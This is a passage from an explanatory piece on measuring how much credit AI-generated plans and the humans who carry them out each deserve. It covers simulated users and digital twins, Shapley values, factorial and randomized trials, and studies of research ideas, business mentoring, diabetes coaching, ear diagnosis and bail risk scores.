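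The chatbots in that study date from 2024, and newer models might make better simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-5.1, as simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The researchers also had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task success and feedback, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

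The simulated customers gave all their details at once, were unusually cooperative, and tried something else instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were also worse stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

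A good simulator may still predict an agent's average success rate nearly as well as a small human sample would, even if its customers don't talk like people. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people playing customers at each level. For the model closest to the human results, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. Real customers with money at stake might behave differently than people playing a role, though.

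### Digital twins of particular people

Crediting a particular technician, rather than technicians in general, requires a model of that technician. Researchers call a model of one person a *digital twin*. They usually make one by giving a language model the person's answers to a long questionnaire and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes promising early results in which digital twins of 2,058 Americans predicted those people's answers with an accuracy of about 0.72. People don't always repeat their answers two weeks later, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. By that measure, the twins scored 0.88, where 1 would mean that a twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person's earlier answers do.

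Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. Each person's twin was a model given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

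| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers made them barely more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. The correlation, which measures how well the twins could tell people apart, did improve, but at 0.20 it means they accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. They did better on averages, with a mean answer to a question about as close to the true mean as the mean from a survey of ten people would be.

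A more recent test, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), had models predict personality scores from text that people had written. It similarly concluded that a model can have a low average error even if it mostly predicts typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only to a limited degree.

If a firm used a model with this weakness to fill in the whole table of repair success rates, this technician would get the same rates as everyone else. The technician's difference reward of 0.20 and the interaction of 0.15 would both fall to zero, because both depend on this technician differing from a typical one. The planner would keep a credit of 0.10. Answering questionnaires is very different from repair work, and a model trained on a technician's past jobs might do better, but it would have to capture the individual differences that these twins mostly missed.

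### When the plan changes the simulated person

A language model can also start playing a different person when the plan changes. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. An experiment meant to compare two coaches with the same client would then also change the client.

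In a randomized trial, the people in both groups have the same mix of traits on average, because nobody's past depends on which coach they get. Let $X$ stand for a person's hidden traits, $L$ for the traits in the prompt and $A$ for the coach. Lin and colleagues write the simulated average outcome as

$$E[Y \mid A, L] = \int E[Y \mid A, X, L]\; P(X \mid A, L)\, dX.$$

The last term is a problem because it depends on $A$. For real people in a trial, it would be $P(X \mid L)$. Language models learn from text in which athletes tend to have technical conversations about exercise, so a technical conversation makes the simulated person more likely to be an athlete.

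The wording of a repair plan could change how skilled a technician a model plays. Suppose a developer asks a model to play a typical technician. The AI plan is full of technical terms, so the model plays a more skilled one and succeeds 80% of the time. With the standard plan, it plays a typical technician and succeeds 50% of the time. The planner's credit comes out as 0.30 instead of the correct 0.10 because it includes the difference in skill between the two technicians.

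Lin and colleagues propose testing for drift by asking the simulated person, after the conversation, about something the coach couldn't have changed, such as the person's race. If the answers differ depending on the coach, the model has drifted. They found drift in several families of language models. To reduce it, they suggest adding more traits to the prompt so that the model has less to infer. This reduced the bias substantially when the traits were relevant to the experiment, but less relevant traits gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the bias worse. For a repair plan, a developer could ask the simulated technician about years of experience, and put a fixed number in the prompt if the answer depends on the plan.

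### How large an error would reverse the split

Suppose the firm has only ever given this technician AI plans. The firm can then get every success rate in the repair example from its records, except the technician's rate with the standard plan. That rate is 0.55, but the firm has to estimate it with a human model.

In the replacement version of the Shapley value, the gap between the planner's credit and the technician's has a simple form. Write $v(P)$ for the success rate with the AI plan and a typical technician, and $v(T)$ for the rate with the standard plan and this technician. The other two rates cancel when we subtract one credit from the other, which leaves

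$$\phi_P - \phi_T = v(P) - v(T) = 0.60 - 0.55 = 0.05.$$

The planner therefore gets more credit only if the model's prediction is below 0.60. An error that raises the prediction by more than 5 percentage points reverses the split.

| Predicted success rate with the standard plan | Planner's credit | Technician's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.55 (correct) | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
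| 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.255 |

In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did better than real ones by at least 13 percentage points at choosing what to do and at least 26 at naming a condition. The last row of the table shows the effect of a 26-point error in this example. The planner's difference reward would be $0.80 - 0.81 = -0.01$, so the firm would conclude that the AI plan is slightly worse than the standard one for this technician, when it actually raises the success rate by 25 points. Even switching language models, which changed success rates by up to 9 points in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, could determine who gets more credit.

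The firm could try to cancel the error by simulating both plans. If the model overestimates each by 10 points, the planner's difference reward is $0.90 - 0.65 = 0.25$, which is correct. But this works only if the error is the same for both plans. In the Overcooked kitchen where cooperation was optional, the human model overstated the score by 24 points for COLE and by 119 for HSP. User drift also produces errors that depend on the plan.

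The absence version is safer in that the technician gets at least as much credit as the planner whatever the model predicts. This is because a planner without a technician repairs nothing, so $v(P)$ is zero. But every 10 points of error in the model's prediction still moves 5 points of credit from one party to the other.

An employer may want to be more careful when using the numbers to assign blame. In their paper on blame attribution, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the analyst is unsure how the agents behave. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one innocent person. Following this rule may leave some blame unassigned. In their experiments, methods that assigned more of the total blame were typically more sensitive to errors about the agents' behavior.

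The firm could also check the human model by giving this technician the standard plan on some real jobs. With about 100 jobs, the estimated success rate would have a standard error of 5 points, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the split. The firm would need nearly 400 jobs to show with reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 0.60.

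## Randomized trials in which people carry out assigned plans

A firm needs a human model only because it never saw how its technicians would have done with the other plan. If the firm assigns plans to jobs at random, it can estimate that missing outcome from real technicians' results, but only as an average.

### Why a coin flip is enough

Let $Y_i(\text{AI})$ be the result of repair job $i$ if the technician gets the AI plan and responds to it, and $Y_i(\text{std})$ the same for the standard plan. Nobody can observe the planner's difference reward on one job, $d_i = Y_i(\text{AI}) - Y_i(\text{std})$. But the coin has no connection to the machine or the technician, so the jobs that get the AI plan are, on average, like all the other jobs. Their mean result therefore estimates how *all* the jobs would have gone under the AI plan, including those that got the standard one. The same is true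 of the standard plan, so

$$E[Y \mid \text{AI}] - E[Y \mid \text{std}] = E[Y(\text{AI})] - E[Y(\text{std})] = E[d].$$

Random assignment justifies the first equals sign. The second is arithmetic, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences.

A tiny example makes this easier to check. Suppose there are four jobs, and we could see both outcomes for each:

| Job | With the AI plan | With the standard plan | Difference reward |
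|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs | Runs | 0 |
| B | Runs | Fails | 1 |
| C | Runs | Fails | 1 |
| D | Fails | Runs | −1 |

The average difference reward is 0.25. If the firm randomly picks two of the four jobs for the AI plan, there are six possible picks. Three give a gap in success rates of 0.5 and three give a gap of 0, for an average of 0.25. No single pick gives the right answer. A bigger trial would fix that, but no trial of any size would reveal that the AI plan spoiled job D.

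The method assumes that the plan on one job doesn't affect the result of another. A technician who learns a trick from Monday's AI plan may use it on Tuesday's standard-plan job, which would make the AI plan look less useful than it is. The firm could avoid this by flipping one coin per technician instead of one per job, as long as technicians in different groups don't share tips. But forty technicians would then provide only forty random assignments, however many machines they repair, and the estimate would be much noisier if their skills differ a lot.

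### Filling in all four success rates

The firm can also randomize the executor, in what statisticians call a two-by-two factorial design. It would assign each job at random to this technician or a typical one, and separately flip a coin to choose the plan. The success rates of the four resulting groups estimate the four coalition values in the replacement version of the repair example: 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.80.

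The planner's Shapley value of 0.175 is the average of the plan's effects with the two kinds of technician, which in a factorial experiment is called the plan's *main effect*. The main effects in a two-by-two trial are therefore also Shapley values. In the absence version, the firm can skip the groups without a technician, since it knows those machines won't run.

Some of these quantities take far more data than others. The table gives standard errors for two sizes of trial.

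| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 100 jobs per group | Standard error, 400 jobs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's Shapley value | 0.175 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Technician's Shapley value | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Planner's value minus technician's | 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Interaction | 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.047 |

With 100 jobs per group, the firm could probably show that both parties deserve some credit, but it couldn't reliably tell the interaction from zero. For an 80% chance of showing that the planner deserves more credit than the technician, it would need about 1,500 jobs in each of the two groups that determine the ranking. In one of those groups, this technician works from the standard plan. At two such jobs a day, filling that group would take about three years, and the technician would have changed a good deal by then.

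Trials that fill in all four groups seem to be rare in research on AI. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) calls for such trials in science, with different stages of the work randomly assigned to AI systems or human researchers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) splits the credit without such a trial, by comparing AI-generated economics papers with human ones. The AI papers trail by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution quality. The study attributes 29% of the overall gap to execution, which is 0.90 divided by the sum of the two gaps.

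That percentage is hard to interpret. Comparing AI papers with human papers covers only two of the four combinations, since it leaves out people carrying out AI ideas and AI systems carrying out human ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether a good researcher could have made some of the AI's ideas work. Adding the two gaps together also assumes no interaction between who came up with the idea and who carried it out.

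### Forty-three researchers and somebody else's idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran one half of the two-by-two design. People carried out all the ideas, which came from either an AI or human experts. In an earlier study by the same team, reviewers who read only the ideas rated the AI's as more novel. The new trial tested what happened when people carried ideas out.

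The ideas were all proposals for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as math, safety and factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI ideas. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, so people worked in areas they knew but couldn't pick the most promising idea. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where an idea came from. Otherwise, people might have worked less hard on ideas they knew a machine wrote, and the trial would have partly measured their opinion of AI.

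Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with expert ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, with scores from 1 to 10.

| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
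| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the expert ideas on all four measures. Carrying them out lowered their effectiveness score by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the expert ideas, and their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The AI ideas finished with lower scores than the expert ideas on all four, but none of those final differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point.

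The expert ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty if each review counts as a separate data point. But four reviews of one paper aren't four separate tests of the idea behind it, and Si and colleagues accept that they can't confirm a difference after execution.

Only the final scores measure the planner's credit. With expert ideas as the default, the AI's average difference reward for effectiveness was −0.66 points. If project scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as the reported p-value roughly implies, the 95% interval is about −1.6 to 0.3. The AI's ideas may have been clearly worse than the experts' or slightly better.

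The paper's headline result is the drop in scores, which depends partly on reviewers' initial scores. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.83 points more than those of the expert ideas. The AI ideas had led by 1.17 points on paper and trailed by 0.66 at the end, so nearly two-thirds of the 1.83 points comes from scores that reviewers gave before anyone had run an experiment.

Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. That works only if ideas that scored well before being carried out also tended to score well afterwards, but the correlation between the two effectiveness scores was just 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for expert ideas. With correlations that low, subtracting the earlier score adds noise instead of removing it. The drop is good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas, which should worry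 anyone who chooses plans by reading them, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI's plans work less well.

The reviewers' comments suggest why they overrated the ideas. When they read only an idea, they often assumed that the method would work. The finished paper showed them whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem in a blind test of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the text preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs.

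### How far the executors could change the plan

A trial like this would fail if participants quietly replaced bad ideas with their own. Si and colleagues therefore banned substantial changes to the proposed method but allowed changes to experimental details, and they checked every change participants wanted to make. Participants made an average of 3.1 changes to AI ideas and 2.9 to expert ideas. These were mostly to details such as datasets, sample sizes and the choice of language model; one AI idea, for example, called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

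The AI also tended to propose large studies with human raters, which the researchers couldn't afford. In six projects they used automatic scoring instead, and in at least one of these a reviewer complained about the lack of human judgment. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the conclusions.

Reviewers compared each finished paper with the original outline and gave almost identical scores for faithfulness, 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for expert ideas, where 6 means that the core idea survived with some notable changes. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. The executors therefore seem to have treated the two kinds of idea alike. Because of this control, the trial measured how good the ideas were for executors who had to stick to them, whereas a technician can usually override a plan that looks wrong.

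Researchers with AI ideas worked for an average of 93.7 hours, and those with expert ideas for 112.6. Because people put in these hours after they received the idea, the AI ideas may have caused the difference by being quicker to test or less interesting. If so, adjusting the scores for hours, on the grounds that more work makes a better paper, would remove part of the effect that the trial set out to measure. This would be a milder version of COMA's mistake of holding the technician's actions fixed while changing the plan. With so few people, the gap in hours may also be chance, which is how Si and colleagues interpret it.

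Dropout is a bigger worry. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, 22 of them for personal reasons. Personal reasons can depend on the plan, because someone assigned a dull or confusing idea may be less willing to make time for it. If this happened more often with one source of ideas, the groups of researchers who finished would no longer be comparable.

The remaining dropout had an idea so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method, so the team ended that project and excluded it. Excluding it makes sense in a study of ideas, but a plant manager would count an unusable plan as a failure. Including it with the lowest possible overall score of 1 would widen the experts' lead from 0.56 points to 0.66 if the idea was the AI's, or narrow it to 0.41 if it was an expert's.

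Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the −0.66 describes a planner that hardly anyone would choose now. No later trial seems to have repeated the experiment with people. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built an automated executor that could implement a large fraction of the ideas newer models proposed. Training a model on the results improved its average idea but not its best ones, because it settled on simple ideas. An automated executor makes it easy to re-run an idea, but the results show how well the planner works with that software, not with researchers.

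### The cost of judging one idea

Si and colleagues gave each idea to one researcher. We can write the score of idea $i$ in the hands of researcher $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is what the idea adds, $b_j$ is what the researcher adds, $c_{ij}$ is their interaction and $e_{ij}$ is luck. Averaging over two dozen projects makes the researchers' strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel. In any one project, though, the data contain only the sum. One AI idea, for trimming the context given to a language model, ended with an overall score of 5.0. Another, for measuring a model's uncertainty, got 2.3. The ideas may differ in quality, or the researchers may, or perhaps the second idea needed a skill that its researcher lacked.

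The direct way to find out is to give the same two ideas to many researchers at random. The standard formula for the number of executions per idea is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the difference worth detecting. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. They correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With $\sigma = 1.6$ and $\delta = 0.7$,

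$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.56 \times 7.85}{0.49} \approx 82.$$

Comparing two ideas about prompting would therefore take about 164 executions, or roughly 17,000 hours of work. At the trial's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, pay alone would come to about $436,000. If people dropped out at the same rate as before, the organizers would have to recruit about 250 researchers.

This is probably somewhat pessimistic, because the 1.6 points include differences between ideas, which disappear when everyone in a group works on the same one. If ideas account for half of the variance, 41 executions per idea would be enough. Even then, the result would be the idea's average credit with researchers like these, not how much the idea contributed to one particular paper.

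By the same formula, the original trial would have needed about 82 projects on each side, rather than 24 and 19, to detect a 0.7-point difference between AI and expert ideas in general. A trial of its actual size would detect a difference that large only about 30% of the time.

A cheaper design would give each of 21 ideas to two researchers, at about the same cost as the original trial. The correlation between each idea's two scores would estimate the share of variation that comes from the ideas rather than from everything else. With only 21 pairs the estimate would be rough, since a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show up as 0.2 or 0.8. Firms whose staff already work in changing combinations may have records of repeated pairings that provide some of this information without an experiment.

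### A business mentor that helped some owners and hurt others

In the repair example, the AI plan helps everyone but helps this technician more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found a case in which AI advice seems to help some kinds of executor and hurt others. They recruited 640 people running small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly assigned 322 of them to get an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 a standard business guide.

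The guide was the baseline in this comparison, and hardly anyone used it. Only one owner mentioned it when describing recent changes to their business. Earlier research also found that such guides rarely have any effect, so the trial comes close to comparing the mentor with no advice.

Over the following two months, the mentor had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the researchers had already planned to look separately at owners who performed above or below the median before the trial. According to the version in the journal *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the mentor made low performers nearly 10% worse off, while high performers may have gained more than 15%.

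The evidence that low performers were harmed is stronger than the evidence that high performers benefited. In the working paper, the effect was −0.09 standard deviations for low performers (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03) and 0.19 for high performers (95% interval −0.02 to 0.38). The difference between the two groups remained significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

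These figures fit into the two-by-two design, with the mentor or the guide as the plan source and high or low performers as the executor type. The mentor's main effect is the average of −0.09 and 0.19, or 0.05. The interaction is 0.28, more than five times as large. If a fraction $h$ of the owners are high performers, the mentor's average credit is

$$-0.09 + 0.28h,$$

which is zero when about a third of them are. So the same mentor could earn negative, zero or positive average credit depending on whom the researchers had recruited. A firm that reads about a successful trial of an AI planner should check whether its own staff resemble the people in it.

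The trial randomized who got the mentor but not who was a high performer, and high performers may also have had more savings or better locations. The trial therefore shows that the mentor's effect differed between high performers and other owners, but not that making an owner better at business would make the advice more useful to them.

Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages. The assistant usually answered a question with three to five suggestions, and owners received about 24 suggestions on average. High and low performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program trained to guess an owner's group from their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The groups seem to have differed in what they did with the advice. Low performers with the mentor were about 12 percentage points more likely than those with the guide to mention discounts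 or advertising, which can easily cost more than they bring in. High performers more often made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

This explanation is less certain than the effects themselves. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues reported nearly the same effects but attributed them to low performers asking about harder problems. Later versions dropped that explanation because closer analysis found that the two groups asked similar questions. Randomization supports the claim that the mentor affected the two groups differently, but the explanation for the difference is based on an exploratory reading of what people wrote.

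Even if the current explanation is right, it doesn't settle who is to blame for the losses. The low performers picked the wrong suggestions, but they would have had less chance to do so if the mentor had offered fewer bad ones. In the customer-support study, by contrast, AI suggestions helped the weaker workers most. Otis and colleagues point out that earlier trials mostly used narrow tasks, where the AI's suggestions are nearly all good or nearly all bad, so people's judgment about which to follow matters less.

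### Trials in the laboratory and the clinic

Some executors can't do much with any advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with language models or with only the internet. The AI group got help on request rather than a fixed plan. In that group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the others. The uncertainty in the difference is about 7 or 8 percentage points in either direction. When nearly everyone fails, good and bad advice lead to the same result, so a trial can reveal little about the advice's quality. Trained biologists might have made better use of the advice.

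A larger trial had patients carry out health advice from an AI. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) to either an app or a year-long remote program with human coaches. The app works without a human coach and learns from a user's behavior which prompts about exercise, weight and food to send. Patients succeeded if they lost enough weight, lost slightly less but exercised regularly, or lowered their blood sugar by a set amount.

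After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had succeeded. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review that includes the trial, gives a lower 95% bound of −8.2 percentage points for the difference, so the app could plausibly be several points worse than the coaches.

With a human coach as the default, the app's average difference reward is about zero. The app may still have helped patients, because a planner that matches a good human planner always scores zero in this comparison. A health system deciding whether to replace its coaches needs this comparison. One that has no coaches would want to know how patients do without a program, which this trial can't show because it had no such group.

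Although the success rates were equal, people in the app group were more likely to start and complete their program. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), 93.4% of the app group started and 63.9% completed it, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% of the coached group. The people who finished aren't comparable, because someone who keeps up with a year of scheduled sessions may be more determined than someone who keeps an app on their phone. The equal success rates therefore don't show that the coaches did more for each person who finished. The fair comparison is between everyone referred to each program, and it includes the app's advantage of being easier to start.

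Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, later looked at 151 people in the app group. The third who opened the app on the most days had 2.59 times the odds of success of the third who opened it on the fewest. The trial randomly assigned who received the app, but patients chose how much to use it, so this result could have several explanations. Following the app's advice could work, motivated people could be more likely both to open health apps and to lose weight, or people could enjoy opening an app that shows them losing weight.

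## Trials in which people may reject the AI's advice

The diabetes trial randomly assigned the app, but patients decided how much to use it. Similarly, a firm testing a planner can choose at random which jobs get the AI plan, but the technician decides whether to follow it. Such a trial can estimate two effects. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of offering the plan, whether or not anyone follows it. The *complier effect* is the effect of following the plan, among jobs where the offer leads the technician to follow it.

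### Offering a plan and following it

In the earlier example, the technician rejects the AI plan on the 20 jobs in every 100 that smell of burnt insulation. The table shows how many machines run if the technician then does whatever they would have done with the standard plan.

| | 80 jobs without the smell | 20 jobs with the smell | All 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm offers the AI plan | 70 | 10 | 80 |
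| Firm offers the standard plan | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Firm forces the technician to follow the AI plan | 70 | 4 | 74 |

The intention-to-treat effect is 80 − 55, or 25 more machines per 100 jobs. It equals the planner's difference reward, because rejecting a plan is one way of responding to it.

On the 80 jobs where the technician follows the AI plan, it raises the number of running machines from 45 to 70, so the complier effect is 25 in 80, or 31 percentage points. The firm can't observe the 45 directly, because nobody records the smell. But if an offer changes nothing when the technician rejects it, the whole gain must come from the followed jobs:

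$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{share of offers followed}} = \frac{0.25}{0.80} \approx 0.31.$$

This calculation relies on three assumptions. The first is that the firm assigns the offers at random. The second is that no technician would follow the AI plan only when the firm *doesn't* offer it, which is easy to guarantee if technicians who aren't offered the plan can't access it. The third, which statisticians call the *exclusion restriction*, is that the offer affects the result only by getting the technician to follow the plan.

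The exclusion restriction is the doubtful assumption. Suppose that on the 20 jobs where the technician rejected the AI's plan, ideas from the plan still saved 4 of the 10 machines that ran. With the standard plan, only 6 of those 20 machines would have run, along with 49 of the other 80. Following the AI's plan would then raise the number of successes on those 80 jobs from 49 to 70, or 26 percentage points, but the formula would still give 31.

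Neither effect measures what would happen if the firm banned overrides. In the table's last row, a ban lowers the number of running machines from 80 to 74, because the technician had good reason to reject those 20 plans.

### Why accepted advice looks good

Comparing the jobs where the technician followed the plan with those where they rejected it can overstate the plan's effect. In the burnt-insulation example, this comparison makes following the plan look 37.5 points better than rejecting it, which is more than the plan's true effect on either set of jobs.

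The error can be much larger. Even if a planner's advice makes no difference, technicians might follow it on 60 routine faults and fix 54, but distrust and reject it on 40 difficult faults and fix only 8. Followed plans would then succeed 90% of the time and rejected ones 20%, although in a randomized trial, 62 of every 100 jobs would succeed with or without the planner. If technicians instead followed the AI only when they were stuck, comparing followed and rejected plans could make a good planner look harmful.

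*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows the problem among real clinicians. They diagnosed images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. The AI's diagnosis differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted it in 395 of those. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

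The clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 cases and were right in 33 of them. The AI must have been wrong in those 33, so it was right in at most 68% of the rejected cases, and accepting its advice would have raised accuracy on them by at most 37 percentage points. A gain of 64 points would require the AI to be as accurate on the rejected cases as on the accepted ones, where it was wrong only 4% of the time. The clinicians were therefore much more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was wrong, though they also rejected some good advice.

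This study could also measure the benefit directly, because the clinicians gave an answer before they saw the AI's. They then corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 26 points. The AI had agreed with 33 of those 46 correct diagnoses, so not every change came from taking its advice. This before-and-after comparison is possible because diagnosing an ear image doesn't change it, whereas a repair changes the machine.

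### A risk score for judges

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report what they believe was the first randomized trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The court commissioners who use the scores don't have to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

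Court staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The first year's data covered 1,891 people. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose scores he or she did not see, and also to 705 of the 948 whose scores were shown. In the following year, 28.0% of the first group and 27.3% of the second committed a new crime. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect, although they found tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men.

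The totals are identical because small changes in both directions cancelled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
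| Either | 70% | 76% |

The judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations that staff had kept hidden, so agreement is a poor measure of following advice. Seeing the score raised agreement by only about 5.6 points, so a complier effect would apply to about 6% of cases and would be almost useless. Showing the score changed the rate of new crimes by −0.7 points, give or take 4. Dividing by 0.056 to estimate the complier effect gives −12 points, give or take 72.

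Imai and colleagues divided people into three types to test whether the score improved decisions. "Safe" people would commit no new crime whatever the judge decided, "risky" people would commit one either way, and people in "preventable" cases would commit one only if the judge released them. A useful score would lead the judge to be stricter in preventable cases and more lenient with safe people.

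Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, but the trial still provides some information. Suppose that the score affects crime only through the judge's decision, and that a stricter decision never causes a crime. Showing the score can then reduce crime only by making the judge stricter in preventable cases, so

$$\text{added strictness in preventable cases} = \frac{\text{crime rate without score} - \text{crime rate with score}}{\text{share of preventable cases}}.$$

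The trial measures the numerator of this fraction but not the denominator, because nobody sees what people held on bail would have done if released. The data therefore give only the sign of the effect and bounds on its size. If we treat all cash bail as one decision, the published counts for new crimes put the effect between 2 and 100 percentage points. Even the sign is uncertain, since the 0.7-point difference in crime rates could easily be due to chance.

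To get a single number, Imai and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike on average, whatever the judge decided for them. This assumption could easily fail, because the judge also reads a police officer's account of the incident and may hear about the person's job and family. They test how their results would change if it failed.

### The judge, the score and the two together

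Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the number of mistakes when the judge decides alone, when the judge sees the score, and when the score alone decides. They count a signature bond as a *false negative* if the person then commits a crime, and cash bail as a *false positive* if the person would not have committed a crime on a signature bond.

The court's records show the false negatives but not the false positives. We can still learn from the trial how showing the score changes the number of false positives. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a bond gets either a bond (a true negative) or bail (a false positive). Random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both groups, on average, so if showing the score raises true negatives by one percentage point, it must lower false positives by one point.

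| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Based on the counts that Imai and colleagues published, false negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant improvement, though neither result shows that the score doesn't help.

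The score never decided a case by itself, so its performance alone is harder to measure. In 195 of the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score, it recommended bail but the judge gave a bond, so the records show which decision was right. In another 89, the judge imposed bail although the score recommended a bond, and the records can't show how many of those people would have committed crimes on a bond. The number could be anywhere from none, which would make the score right every time, to all 89, which would make the judge right every time. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide.

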